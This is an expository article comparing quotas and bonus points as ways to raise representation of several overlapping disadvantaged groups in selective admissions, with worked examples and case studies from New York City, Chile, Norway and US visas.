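# Quotas and bonus points for several disadvantaged groups at once in school admissions and similar selection

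## Quotas and bonus points, and how they work with one group

Selective schools, universities and public employers often have more applicants than places, and many choose by ranking applicants on a score. Members of disadvantaged groups tend to score lower on the usual measures, so ranking by score alone admits fewer of them than their share of the applicants would suggest. Two common remedies are quotas and bonus points. A quota assigns a number or share of the places to a group, while bonus points raise the scores of the group's members before the ranking. India has reserved seats by caste, Paris has given extra points to low-income pupils, and Norway has given them to whichever sex is underrepresented on a degree programme. The two remedies can admit exactly the same people when there is only one group to favour, but this equivalence can fail when there are several overlapping groups (such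 as low-income pupils, pupils still learning the language and pupils with disabilities), which is the source of most of the difficulty in the subject.

### Scores, cutoffs and disparity

In score-based selection the selector computes one number for each applicant and admits from the top until the places run out. The formula may be quite homely. One New York City high school, which Gale and Marian describe in *Explaining Monotonic Ranking Functions* (2021), gave up to 35 points for course grades, 35 for state tests and 30 for attendance and punctuality. The lowest score admitted is the cutoff, and nobody can read it off the formula, because it depends on who else applies. This school had around 100 seats and 1,800 applicants, many of them strong. Its cutoff ended up at 100 points out of 100, with a lottery among the pupils who had reached it. (In a field that crowded, a single bonus point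 would lift every recipient with a perfect score clear of the lottery, so the size of a bonus means little until one knows how the scores are spread.)

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the selector wants fair representation, such as low income, sex, caste or disability. It need not affect the score. Gale and Marian (2023), in *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking*, measure how far a selection departs from fair representation by what they call disparity, which is a group's share of those selected minus its share of the applicant pool. Zero means proportional representation. If 30% of the pool is low-income and 20% of the selection is, the disparity is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. The paper prints this example as 0.1, without the sign, but its formula makes under-representation negative. Low-income pupils would have to replace one in ten of those admitted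 for the selection to match the pool.

With several protected attributes, disparity is a vector with one entry for each attribute. The disparity norm reduces this vector to a single number, its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues (2019) use another measure in *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection*. They subtract the admission rate of everyone outside the group from the admission rate inside it. Both measures reach zero at the same point, but their other values can differ a good deal.

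People disagree about whether proportional representation is fair. Someone who thinks places should go to the applicants with the highest scores will object whenever a lower-scoring applicant gets in ahead of a higher-scoring one. Economists who study matching call the rejected applicant's complaint "justified envy", and any quota or bonus that changes the outcome produces some of it. Mathioudakis and colleagues adopt proportionality but point readers to a published criticism of it. Gale and Marian defend it on practical grounds, since it is easy to explain and requires no theory of where the bias in the scores came from. They also cite a proof that different measures of fairness are incompatible, so a selector has to choose one first. The discussion below measures fairness by proportionality because the studies do, without assuming that it is the right standard.

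### One group and four seats

Suppose a school has four seats and ten applicants. Group A, whose members hold the protected attribute, scores 88, 82, 75 and 70. Group B scores 95, 92, 90, 86, 84 and 80. On score alone the school admits 95, 92, 90 and 88, and only the last of these belongs to group A. The group makes up 40% of the pool and 25% of the class, a disparity of −0.15. (By the measure of Mathioudakis and colleagues the figure is −0.25, since one in four of group A gets in and one in two of group B.)

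Now suppose the school promises group A at least two of the four seats. The applicant with 88 already fills one of them. The best remaining group A applicant, with 82, takes the other, and the group B applicant with 90 loses a seat. The class becomes 95, 92, 88 and 82. A quota that counts group members admitted on score alone is called a minimum guarantee.

A bonus of more than 8 but less than 17 points admits the same four people as the guarantee. It must exceed 8 for the group A applicant with 82 to overtake the applicant with 90, and stay below 17 so that the next member of group A, with 75, does not overtake the applicant with 92. Both methods move group A's disparity to +0.10. No rule could bring it to zero, because 40% of four seats is 1.6 seats.

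The guarantee and the bonus match because they produce the same cutoffs. Under the guarantee, the lowest score admitted is 82 from group A and 92 from group B. Adding 10 points to group A's scores and then applying a common cutoff of 92 has the same effect. Mathioudakis and colleagues define a quota as a separate cutoff for each group, and a bonus as points added to the score before one cutoff is applied to everybody. They prove the general version of this equivalence in their study of a Chilean engineering school. UNICAMP, a large Brazilian university, added points to the admission-exam scores of applicants from public high schools, and Estevan, Gall and Morin (2017), in *Redistribution without distortion*, found that this significantly raised those applicants' chances of admission.

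A school could also reach two members of group A by capping group B at two. A cap is a quota too, and public bodies use them. For example, the lottery for United States diversity visas awards up to 55,000 a year, with at most 7% going to people born in any one country. But if only one member of group A had applied, a cap of two on group B would have left a seat empty. A cap can also exclude a strong applicant in favour of a weaker one from another group. In an example in *Diversity as Majorization* (2026), eight applicants of four types compete for six places, and the fourth member of the largest type loses to someone with lower priority.

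When pupils choose among many schools, caps on majority pupils can hurt the minority pupils they are meant to help. Earlier theory had shown only that this could happen, but Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim (2013) found in simulations that it is fairly common. They propose instead giving minority pupils higher priority until they fill a reserved number of seats. The reserve is a minimum guarantee, and other pupils can take the seats if too few minority pupils apply.

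The remaining form of quota, the set-aside, looks like a guarantee on paper. A school with a set-aside keeps some seats for group members in addition to any open seats that members win on score. It differs from a guarantee in the processing order, which is whether the school fills the reserved seats before or after the open ones. If the school fills the reserved seats first, the strongest group members take them, and the rest must compete for open seats. If it fills the open seats first, the strongest members may win some of those, and the reserved seats go to members further down the list.

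American work visas show how much the order of filling reserved and ordinary places can matter. Each year the United States issues 65,000 H-1B visas to skilled foreign workers and a further 20,000 to applicants with advanced degrees from American institutions. Arnosti (2025) recounts in *Algorithms for Affirmative Action* that in 2005 officials handed out the ordinary visas first, to people with and without such degrees, so degree holders received the full 20,000 on top of the ordinary visas they got. In several later years officials gave out the reserved visas first. In one of Arnosti's classroom exercises, the same list of applicants yields 44,600 degree holders under the 2005 order and 33,300 under the later one, although the law set the same number of visas of each type. Arnosti also cites laboratory experiments in which many people understood that the number of reserved places matters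 but missed that the order does too.

### When the scores shift

So far, the guarantee and the bonus are two ways of describing the same policy. They become different policies when the school must set its rule before it sees the applicants, as schools that publish their criteria in advance usually must.

Suppose the school announces either a guarantee of two seats or a bonus of 10 points, and the next year group A scores 9 points higher, at 97, 91, 84 and 79, while group B's scores stay the same. Group A still gets two seats under the guarantee, which is no longer needed because the members with 97 and 91 get in on score alone. The bonus raises group A's scores to 107, 101, 94 and 89, which puts three of its members in the top four. If group A instead scores 9 points lower than in the first year, the bonus admits too few members, only one, while the guarantee still admits two, with scores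 of 79 and 73.

| Group A's scores | Members admitted on score alone | With a guarantee of two | With a bonus of 10 | With a set-aside of two, open seats first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88, 82, 75, 70 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 97, 91, 84, 79 (9 higher) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 79, 73, 66, 61 (9 lower) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A quota fixes the number admitted from a group and lets the score gap between the last admitted members of each group vary. That gap was 10 points in the first year (82 against 92) and 1 point in the better year (91 against 92). With bonus points, the concession stays at 10 points and the number admitted varies. A quota that is a minimum guarantee sets only a lower limit on the number, so if three members of group A got in on score alone, the third would still be admitted.

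Çelebi and Flynn (2024) show the same contrast with a small model in *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms*. Minority applicants are a share κ of all applicants, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Every majority applicant has the same score ω, which the school does not know in advance. With a bonus of α, a minority applicant gets in if their score plus α is above ω, so the minority applicants admitted are a share κ(1 + α − ω) of all applicants. If κ = 0.4 and α = 0.1, that share is 0.12 when ω is 0.8 and 0.16 when ω is 0.7. A quota filled before the open seats admits the same number of minority applicants in both cases.

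They liken this to a question that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1974, whether a regulator should fix a price and let the quantity vary or fix the quantity and let the price vary. With bonus points, a school admits more minority students in years when they do relatively well and fewer when they do badly, which is an advantage if the school cares about scores. Whether that outweighs not knowing how many will be admitted depends on how much the school minds the number changing from year to year. Çelebi and Flynn study this with data from Chicago.

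Their model also explains why, in the table's good year, a set-aside filled after the open seats admits the same four people as the bonus. In the model, such a quota is equivalent to a bonus because the group gets its reserved seats on top of any open seats it wins, and the number of open seats it wins rises and falls with its scores. The results differ in the bad year, when group A wins no open seats but still gets its two reserved seats. Whether a quota fixes the number of people admitted from a group therefore depends on the processing order.

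Norway has lately been moving from points to quotas for a single attribute, sex, and the arguments there are fairly similar to these. For years the country gave two extra points to women applying to many engineering and technology programmes, and to men applying to veterinary science. Around 2016 the universities of Oslo and Bergen asked to reserve 30% of places in professional psychology for men. According to Kifinfo's *Male gender quotas denied*, the head of Oslo's psychology department said quotas were easier to administer and reached the target more easily than other measures. Oslo's pro-rector, Ragnhild Hennum, feared that points would raise already high grade requirements further.

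The first argument is sound if the school's target is a set number of beneficiaries. The second is weaker than it looks. In the four-seat example, both the guarantee and the bonus raise the lowest successful score in group B from 90 to 92, because one member of that group loses a seat. Bonus points raise that score more than a quota does only if they lead the school to admit more beneficiaries than it intended.

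The education ministry (Kunnskapsdepartementet) rejected the universities' request because the equality law of the time did not allow men the same preferential treatment as women. It has since accepted quotas. Its circular *F-02-24 Forskrift om opptak til høgare utdanning* (December 2024) allowed gender points up to and including admissions for 2026–27. After that, institutions with a persistent imbalance would have to apply for gender-neutral quotas, which secure a certain number of students of both sexes. The ministry's draft regulation, *Forslag til ny forskrift om opptak til høgare utdanning* (March 2025), proposed the same change.

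NITO, the Norwegian engineers' union, opposed it for engineering and technology, arguing that the main problem there is a shortage of women applicants. Hennum had said much the same about men in clinical nutrition, and the ministry acknowledges in its circular that the sex ratio on a programme often mirrors the ratio among its applicants. In that case, the disparity measured against the applicant pool is already close to zero, even if few women or few men applied, and neither a quota nor a bonus can admit people who did not apply.

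### A second attribute

Suppose group A is the low-income pupils, the scores are the first year's, and three of the ten applicants have a disability: the low-income pupil with 75, and the two pupils in group B with 86 and 80. The school could open a single pooled quota to anyone with at least one of the two attributes. A pooled guarantee of two would admit the pupils with 95, 92, 88 and 86, because the reserved seats go to the best scorers in the pool, whichever attribute they have. Or the school could set separate quotas, say two seats for low-income pupils and one for pupils with disabilities. It would then need a rule for whether an admitted pupil with both attributes fills one quota or both.

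If pupils count toward every quota that applies to them, the pupil with 75 fills the disability quota and half of the low-income quota, and the school can admit 95, 92, 88 and 75. If each pupil counts only once, three different pupils must fill the three reserved seats, and the class is 95, 88, 86 and 82. Arnosti illustrates a worry about the first rule with a committee of three that must include a woman and a member of a minority. One minority woman meets both requirements, which leaves the other two places open to anybody, and some will see this as a way round the policy. He uses "quotas" for rules that count people toward every group they belong to and "reserves" for rules that count them once, while Çelebi and Flynn call reserves "quotas" as well. The first rule also allows the class of 95, 88, 86 and 82. That class avoids the 75 but has a weaker second-best pupil, and the school cannot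 tell from scores alone which class is better.

A school could also reserve seats for combinations of attributes. People who share one exact combination, here low income and disability, form an intersectional group, which has only one member in this pool. Three attributes give seven such combinations and ten give 1,023, so most groups would quickly become tiny as attributes were added. The disparity measure does not track these groups, because it treats each attribute separately. Selecting on score alone gives the school disparities of −0.15 for low income and −0.30 for disability, with a norm of 0.34. Both classes that satisfy the separate quotas have disparities of +0.10 and −0.05, with a norm of 0.11, but only one of them includes the pupil with both attributes.

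Gale and Marian raise the questions about counting and combinations as reasons to prefer points, which need no counting rule. Points do need a rule for whether two bonuses add up. For example, a school might give 12 points for low income and 10 for disability. If the bonuses add up, the pupil with 75, who qualifies for both, rises to 97 and gets in, along with the pupils with 95, 88 and 86. If only the larger bonus applies, that pupil stops at 87 and the seat goes to the low-income pupil with 82. Gale and Marian add the bonuses because they hold that disadvantages compound. Only the scores of real applicants can show whether the sum of two bonuses, each set with a whole group in mind, is the right amount for people who belong to both groups.

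## New York City: one quota for several groups compared with computed bonus points

Gale and Marian used the grades and test results of about 80,000 New York City pupils a year to compute a bonus for each of four protected attributes. The bonuses brought the top 5% of pupils much closer to proportional representation than a single pooled quota did. The result is believable, but it compares a policy with four adjustable numbers to a policy with one, and most of the city's high schools do not use a pooled quota of this kind.

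### How the city's high schools fill their seats

Eighth-graders in New York City choose among 700 programmes in 400 high schools, and about 68,000 applied last year, Zimmer reports in *The high school hunt* (2026). (*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) puts the number of programmes closer to 900.) Each pupil ranks as many programmes as they like, each programme ranks its applicants, and the city matches pupils to programmes with a procedure called student-proposing deferred acceptance. In the first round, every pupil applies to their first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps its highest-ranked applicants, up to its number of seats, and rejects the others. Rejected pupils then apply to the next programme on their lists, which may keep them in place of lower-ranked applicants it had provisionally kept. The rounds continue until no rejected pupil has a programme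 left to try.

Last year 58% of applicants got their first choice. A programme cannot know in advance how far down its ranking it will have to go, because that depends on pupils' preferences and on which pupils other programmes want. This uncertainty matters a good deal for bonus points.

Nearly 130 programmes screen applicants by their seventh-grade marks, and another 30 or so also use essays and interviews. NYC Public Schools, the city's education department, now sorts applicants into only four groups by their average in English, maths, science and social studies. For entry in autumn 2026, a pupil needed an average of 94.33 to be in the top 15% citywide and so in group 1. The citywide thresholds for the next three groups were 90.25, 83.33 and 76.67. A programme admits group 1 first, then group 2 and so on, and when a group has more applicants than there are seats left, it assigns those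 seats by random number. In the current round, with applications due on December 4, 2026, the group 1 threshold is 94.67.

A pupil can also enter group 1 by being in the top 15% of their own school with an average of at least 90. The minimum average for group 2 is 80. This works rather like a bonus for pupils at schools where marks are low, worth up to 4.33 points at the cutoff for group 1 and up to 10.25 at the cutoff for group 2. The city does not call it a bonus, and it depends on the school's marks rather than its poverty.

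More than 40 selective schools also set seats aside for pupils who are low-income, learning English or living in temporary housing, according to the education news site Chalkbeat. In the school-by-school list in NYC Public Schools' *Diversity in Admissions*, parts of which date from 2023, however, nearly every high school gives priority to low-income applicants alone. Eleanor Roosevelt High School in Manhattan, for instance, does so for half its seats. One school reserves 18% of its seats for English learners. Only Brooklyn Collaborative Studies has a single quota for all three groups, covering 76% of its seats.

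If a programme with such a priority ranks on marks alone, its diversity seats go first to eligible pupils in group 1, then to those in group 2, and so on until the seats run out. Every screened programme also reserves some seats for pupils with disabilities and fills them in group order. A typical selective school on the list therefore has two separate quotas, one for low income and one for disability, and an English learner who is neither poor nor disabled doesn't benefit from either.

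Six popular Manhattan schools began setting aside 75% of their seats for residents of the borough, according to Chalkbeat's *Six popular Manhattan high schools will prioritize applicants from the borough* (2024), and five of the six are also on the diversity list. One of them, the NYC Lab School, also has a low-income priority for 75% of its seats. If both priorities apply to the whole class, the school can meet them only by giving at least half its seats to low-income Manhattan residents and counting those pupils toward both quotas. If each pupil could count toward only one, the school would need one and a half times as many seats as it has.

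The city's specialized high schools, which admit on a single exam, reserve some seats for disadvantaged pupils through the Discovery Program and fill the open seats first. According to *Discovering Opportunities in New York City's Discovery Program* (2022), the city matches everyone to the open seats, then runs the same procedure on the reserved seats with only the disadvantaged pupils who are still unmatched. Unusually, the eligibility rules for 2023 required a public school pupil both to attend a school where at least 60% of pupils were in economic need and to meet one of several further conditions, such as low family income, foster care or being a recent English learner. Requiring both makes the pool much narrower than accepting anyone with a single attribute would.

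All of this could change soon. Gould (2026) reported in *After being booed at integration forum, NYC chancellor praised* that Kamar Samuels, the schools chancellor, does not favour selective screens but wants to be responsive to communities. On December 4, Kim (2026) reported in *Mamdani's schools chancellor to announce NYC education plan. Will it satisfy critics?* that the city expected to release its first detailed education plan, including a section on integration, within weeks.

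### Computing the bonuses

Gale and Marian simplified the system by ranking all seventh-graders together, as though the whole city had applied to one school, and selecting the top 5%, or roughly 4,000 pupils. They did not simulate the match or anyone's preferences. The score was 0.55 times the pupil's average grade in four core subjects plus 0.45 times their average on the state maths and English tests. They chose this formula to resemble those that several of the city's high schools used in 2017 and 2018. They computed the bonuses from the 2016–17 pupils and then tried them on the 2017–18 pupils, which is the right test for a school that has to publish its bonuses before it sees its applicants.

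Three of the four attributes are yes-or-no: low income (70% of the city's pupils), being an English learner, and receiving special education. The fourth is the Economic Need Index of the pupil's current school, which is the share of its pupils in economic need. Because the index is a number between 0 and 1, the pupil gets the bonus multiplied by the index. With a bonus of 12, a pupil from a school where 90% are in need gets 10.8 points, and one from a school where 30% are in need gets 3.6.

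Their method, the Disparity Compensation Algorithm or DCA, finds the bonuses by repeated correction:

1. Draw 500 pupils at random.
2. Add the current bonuses to their scores, rank them and select the top 5%, which is 25 pupils. (The first round starts from random bonuses.)
3. Measure the disparity of those 25 on each attribute.
4. Move each bonus against its disparity, by subtracting the disparity times a step size. If the disparity for English learners is −0.10 and the step size is 1, their bonus rises by 0.1 points. A bonus that would fall below zero stays at zero, because families might take a negative bonus for a penalty.
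5. Repeat this 100 times with a step size of 1, to reach the right area, and 100 times with a step size of 0.1.
6. Run a further pass with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the step size for each bonus separately. Average the last 100 sets of bonuses and round to the nearest half point.

Many optimisation methods change a number slightly, measure how the outcome changes, and follow the slope. That fails here because a slightly larger bonus usually changes nothing until some pupil crosses the cutoff and the disparity jumps. DCA instead uses the disparity itself as the direction in which to adjust the bonuses. Gale and Marian justify this direction for the case where the algorithm uses all the data. They prove that if replacing an admitted pupil with a rejected one would reduce the disparity norm, the next step gives the rejected pupil more extra points than the admitted one. They do not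 prove that the steps end at the best possible bonuses.

The averaging in the last pass reduces the effect of sampling noise. In a selection of 25, exchanging one pupil changes a disparity by 0.04, so a single sample gives only a rough estimate of the disparity across the whole city. Without the last pass, the algorithm produced somewhat different bonuses, which left nearly twice as much disparity on the test data.

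The method also partly addresses whether bonuses set for whole groups add up to the right amount for people in several of them. DCA sets the bonuses together. Each time it measures the disparity for English learners, the pupils in the sample already have their low-income and special education points, so the overlap between the groups affects every bonus. But DCA does not measure disparity for intersectional groups, so it cannot detect whether, say, low-income English learners in special education are ranked too high or too low.

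### What the bonuses did

On the 2017–18 pupils, whom the algorithm had not seen, the results were as follows.

| | Low income | English learners | School's Economic Need Index | Special education | Disparity norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity on score alone | −0.240 | −0.105 | −0.179 | −0.191 | 0.370 |
| Bonus points | 1 | 11.5 | 12 | 12 | |
| Disparity with the bonuses | −0.010 | −0.017 | +0.005 | −0.028 | 0.034 |

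The norm falls by about 90%. On score alone, low-income pupils make up about 46% of those selected, compared with 70% of pupils in the city. English learners are about a tenth of all pupils, so a disparity of −0.105 means the top 5% contains almost none of them. With the bonuses, all four groups come within three percentage points of their share of all pupils.

The low-income bonus of 1 point is surprisingly small given the gap it is supposed to close. Gale and Marian suggest that the school index already captures much of the same disadvantage, and their other runs support this. When they dropped the index and optimised over the whole ranking, the low-income bonus was 5 points, compared with 2 in a similar run that included the index. The size of a bonus therefore does not measure how disadvantaged a group is, because it depends on which other attributes the school rewards. Under this particular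 set of bonuses, a low-income pupil at a prosperous school gets very little.

Gale and Marian measure how much the selection loses on score with nDCG, a standard index of ranking quality. It adds up the value of those selected, giving more weight to the higher positions, and divides the total by what the original ranking would have achieved. An unchanged ranking gets 1, and theirs gets 0.957. The low-income share of those selected rises by 23 percentage points, so at least 23% of the seats, more than 900 of the 4,000, must have gone to different pupils. The index stays high despite this because the newcomers' scores are fairly close to those of the pupils they replace.

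A city that found this too much could give smaller bonuses. The disparity falls almost linearly as the bonuses grow, so giving half the points removed about half of it.

The disparity norm on score alone was 0.377 in the first year and 0.370 in the second, so the pupils' scores had barely shifted and the second year was a fairly easy test of the bonuses. The first section's example, in which a group's scores rise or fall by 9 points, is a much harder test. The bonuses are also somewhat arbitrary. For another graph, also computed for a selection of 5%, Gale and Marian report 1.5 points for low income, 10.5 for English learners, 12 for the school index and 13 for special education. Differences of half a point or a point would hardly affect the citywide disparities, but they could decide whether some applicants get into a school where many score close to the cutoff.

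### When the school misjudges how many it will admit

The bonuses above suit a school that takes the top 5%. In the real match, no programme knows this percentage in advance. An error matters because the score gap between groups varies along the ranking, so a bonus that suits the expected cutoff may be too large or too small if the actual cutoff is lower.

Gale and Marian tested this by computing bonuses for a 5% selection and applying them to selections of other sizes. The results were good near 5% and worse further away. When they gave the algorithm the true size, its bonuses removed nearly all the disparity at every size they tried. A quota stated as a share of a school's seats avoids this problem because a 60% quota still covers 60% of the seats whether the school takes 100 pupils or 1,000.

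Their remedy is to compute bonuses for many selection sizes at once. The algorithm minimises a weighted average of the disparities at successive positions down the ranking. The weights shrink slowly, by the logarithm of the position, so that the top of the list counts most. This gave bonuses of 2 for low income, 9.5 for English learners, 18.5 for the school index and 13.5 for special education. Disparity was lower at most selection sizes than with the bonuses computed for 5%, but higher around 5%, the size the school thought most likely. This still seems preferable to choosing points without any such calculation, as officials in Paris did, where one school became 83% low-income.

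### One quota against four bonuses

Gale and Marian compare the bonuses with quotas in one paragraph and one graph, apparently added in the 2024 version of the paper. They write that many real systems, including New York's, use one quota for all the attributes together. They found that such a quota reduced disparity in the school data, but by less than the bonuses did. The paragraph does not include the size of the quota or how poor a school had to be for its pupils to qualify. A pooled quota would need a rule for this because the school index has no natural cutoff.

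This describes New York's high schools only loosely, since nearly all of the set-asides on the city's list are based on low income alone, as Gale and Marian acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. The finding is still useful because the city does have pooled quotas, especially in elementary and middle schools, and a small example shows why we would expect them to do badly when schools rank by score.

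Suppose a school has five seats and ten applicants. Four applicants have no protected attribute and score 96, 94, 93 and 91. Four are low-income and score 90, 88, 85 and 80. Two are low-income English learners and score 76 and 72. Low-income pupils are 60% of the pool and English learners are 20%. On score alone, the school admits the four applicants with no protected attribute and the low-income applicant who scored 90, which gives disparities of −0.40 for low income and −0.20 for English learners.

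The school now guarantees three of the five seats, 60%, to anyone with at least one of the two attributes. The pupils with 90, 88 and 85 take them. The low-income disparity disappears and the English learners get nothing, because pupils whose only disadvantage is low income have filled every reserved seat. Making the quota larger does not help for a long time:

| Seats in the pooled quota | Low-income pupils admitted | English learners admitted | Low-income disparity | English learner disparity | Norm |
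|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | +0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The school admits an English learner only if it reserves every seat, and low-income pupils then hold all five. The best norm it can reach by changing only the number of reserved seats is 0.20. If it instead gives 7 points for low income and a further 12 for learning English, it admits the pupils with 96, 94, 90, 88 and 76. Three of the five are then low-income and one is an English learner, which is exactly proportional.

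New York's data resemble this example on a larger scale. Low-income pupils are the largest group and already make up nearly half of the top 5%, so many are just below the cutoff and could take reserved seats. Hardly any English learners are near the top. A quota that removed the disparities for low income and the school index, but left those for the other two attributes unchanged, would still have a norm of about 0.22. This is a rough calculation from the disparities under selection by score alone, and some pupils in special education would surely gain from a real pooled quota. Still, it suggests that the shortfall need not come from a badly chosen quota size.

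The problem comes from filling the pooled quota by score, which favours the pool's highest scorers. A lottery removes that advantage. Brooklyn's District 15, for example, stopped screening middle-school applicants from 2019 and filled seats by lottery, with priority for 52% of seats going to pupils who were low-income, learning English or in temporary housing. The 52% matched these pupils' share of the district, according to Lander's *Testimony to the City Council Education Committee*. In the ten-applicant example, if the school filled its three reserved places by drawing at random from the six eligible pupils, one of the three would on average be an English learner.

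The district's middle schools became much more mixed. Among those of the city's 32 districts, they went from the second most segregated by disadvantage to 19th by 2022–23, according to WXY Studio's *District 15 Diversity Plan Evaluation & Reflection* (2024). The number of schools within the district's target range of 40% to 70% eligible pupils rose from three of 11 to ten of 12. The share of eligible pupils who got their first choice rose from 52% to 83%, while the share for other pupils barely changed, from 45% to 46%.

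It is hard to tell how much of this the quota achieved, because the district abolished screening at the same time, and that alone would have helped pupils with low marks. The figures also count all eligible pupils together, so they don't show whether English learners gained as much as low-income pupils. At two schools in the Sunset Park neighbourhood, more than 90% of pupils were still eligible. The 52% guarantee changes nothing at schools already so far above it, and bonus points would not have helped either, because few ineligible pupils end up there.

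### A limit for each group

In the ten-applicant example, the school could also have reached the proportional class with quotas, by guaranteeing three seats to low-income pupils and one to English learners and letting a pupil count toward both. The pupil with 76 takes the English learner seat, those with 90 and 88 complete the low-income quota, and those with 96 and 94 take the open seats. The two bonuses select the same five pupils, as expected from the equivalence between points and separate quotas. A fair comparison would therefore test four bonuses against four quotas, which Gale and Marian's quota comparison does not do.

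Two of Gale and Marian's other comparisons come closer. In one, they compared DCA with multinomial FA\*IR, a method by Zehlike and colleagues that reorders a finished ranking to meet statistical guarantees for several protected groups. FA\*IR requires groups that do not overlap, so they split the pupils by their exact combination of attributes and, as recommended for the method, protected the three combinations that fared worst. The program was too slow for the whole city, so they used one district with 2,500 pupils and left out the school index.

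| | Low income | English learners | Special education | Norm as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | −0.262 | −0.036 | −0.179 | 0.320 |
| With bonuses of 2, 9 and 5 | +0.009 | −0.011 | +0.001 | 0.007 |
| Multinomial FA\*IR | −0.084 | −0.036 | −0.052 | 0.105 |

The printed norm for the bonuses must be wrong, because the three disparities in that row give a norm of about 0.014, twice the printed figure. The error doesn't change which method performs better. If Gale and Marian selected 5% here too, the class had 125 pupils and each pupil made up 0.008 of it, so the discrepancy is equivalent to about one seat.

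The English learners' column is more informative. It shows that FA\*IR left them exactly where selection on score alone had put them. The method protected only three of the seven combinations of attributes, so quite possibly most English learners fell outside the protected groups or gained nothing within them. Similarly, under the pooled quota, a group with no quota of its own depends on what happens to the others. The evaluation also favoured DCA, because Gale and Marian judged both methods by the disparity norm, which DCA is designed to minimise, while FA\*IR aims at a different kind of guarantee.

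Gale and Marian's other comparison tests their claim about quotas most directly, although they present it as a comparison of speed. It compares DCA with Δ+2, an algorithm from Celis and colleagues that builds a ranking one place at a time. At each step, Δ+2 makes the placement that adds most to ranking quality without exceeding a cap on the number of people of each type. Such caps can secure a group's share much as minimum guarantees do. Gale and Marian set the caps to match the disparities that DCA had achieved, and the two methods then gave very similar results.

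Quotas do about as well as points once each group has its own limit. The single pooled quota fell short because it set only one number for all the groups. Δ+2 did, however, take its targets from DCA and did not have to find them. But a school that wants proportional representation hardly needs an algorithm to find its targets, since they are simply the groups' shares of the pool.

The methods differed in speed, though this may not be decisive. Both took around 30 seconds to select 5% of the pupils, but Δ+2 took about half an hour to select 30%. A school that admits once a year can wait that long, but an official trying out dozens of possible policies would find it tiresome.

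The stronger practical argument for points is that a school can publish its bonuses before anyone applies. A pupil can then work out their own adjusted score and compare it with last year's cutoff. With separate quotas, a pupil can look up last year's cutoff for each group, but someone who belongs to three groups would need to know how the quotas interact. Gale and Marian could compare the methods only within a single year, because Δ+2 works on a list of people who have already applied.

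New York would have to change its present system to get this benefit. Its screened programmes no longer rank pupils by a fine score but sort them into four groups, with a lottery within each, and bonus points work poorly on such coarse scores. Gale and Marian found this when they applied DCA to COMPAS, a tool United States courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, which sorts people into ten levels. The bonuses still reduced the disparities between racial groups considerably, but the disparity changed sharply each time a new level entered the selection. In New York, a bonus added to a pupil's average would matter only if it moved the pupil into a higher group. It would do nothing for a pupil already in group 1, where rank depends on the random number.

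## A Chilean engineering school: when bonus points and separate quotas select the same people

In New York, quotas did about as well as bonus points once every group had its own limit. Mathioudakis and colleagues make a stronger claim in their study of a sought-after engineering degree in Chile. They say that for any set of bonuses, one per protected attribute, some set of separate quotas admits exactly the same people, and vice versa. They prove this for one attribute but omit the proof for several. The claim is very nearly right, and the missing argument also shows how large each bonus has to be.

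### Three policies for one degree

Chilean universities rank applicants on national test scores and high-school grades, and each degree has its own weights. This engineering school gave 45% to mathematics, 30% to school grades, 15% to natural sciences and 10% to language.

The researchers had national records for about 3,500 people who listed the degree among their choices in 2017, including their gender, family income and type of high school, public or private. They also had the first-year university grades of about 3,000 students the school admitted from 2010 to 2014. The weights that best predicted those university grades were 48% for high school grades, 27% for natural sciences, 24% for mathematics and under 2% for language. The school had been giving mathematics almost twice the weight these results supported.

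They then compared reweighting the tests, adding a bonus and setting a quota. They judged each policy by the expected first-year grades of the people it would admit, minus a penalty for any gap in admission rates between a group and everyone else.

Reweighting is attractive because everybody faces the same formula. Cai (2025), in *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection*, points out that criteria which differ by group can carry legal risks. Cai gives the example of a college that counts school grades and an admission test equally and finds too few women among its 500 admissions. Changing the weights to 60% and 40% might be enough to fix this. But reweighting can help a group only through the tests on which its members do relatively well, and suitable weights may not exist. Cai also proves that finding them is NP-hard when the number of scores can grow, which means nobody knows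 a method that is fast in every case. The Chilean team had only four scores, so it could try many weights in small steps.

In Chile, reweighting did worse than bonuses and quotas for income and school type, though the difference was smaller for gender. Bonuses and quotas on a single attribute could remove nearly all of the gap in admission rates with what the researchers called "little loss" in expected grades.

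That estimate of the loss in student performance depends on a prediction that uses only test scores and school grades, so a poor applicant and a rich one with the same marks get the same expected result. The university's records did not include income, so the researchers could not check whether income makes a difference. They do cite evidence that admission scores may understate how well disadvantaged students will do, in which case the true loss would be even smaller. But the prediction probably also has to cover applicants with lower scores than the school used to admit, and there were few past students with such scores to base it on.

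### The bonuses

The best bonuses they found were much smaller when they set all three together than when they treated each attribute alone.

| | Low income | Public high school | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attribute alone | 30 | 35 | 9.4 |
| All three together | 16 | 26 | 7 |

The top applicant had about 833 points and the last one admitted had between 722 and 733, depending on the attribute. Mathioudakis and colleagues call the 9.4-point gender bonus negligible. That seems too strong, since the bonus is almost a tenth of the roughly 100-point range of admitted students' scores.

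The overlap between groups presumably explains this, as it did in New York, since many low-income applicants also went to public schools. A low-income woman from a public school gets 49 points from the joint bonuses. She would have got 74.4 if the school had calculated each bonus separately and added them up. At least for applicants like her, separately calculated bonuses give far too many points.

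With one attribute, finding the bonus that equalises admission rates is easy. If the school admits a fifth of its applicants, it ranks each group separately, finds the score a fifth of the way down each list, and uses the difference between the two scores as the bonus. With several attributes, the researchers started from zero and repeatedly added a small amount to whichever bonus improved the result most. This search is sensible, but it does not guarantee that 16, 26 and 7 are the best possible bonuses.

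### The proof for one attribute

Suppose a school gives low-income applicants a bonus, and they get 30% of the places as a result. The bonus doesn't change the ranking within each income group, so the school admits the highest scorers from each. If the school used a 30% quota instead, it would still take the highest scorers from each group, in the same numbers, and so would admit the same people.

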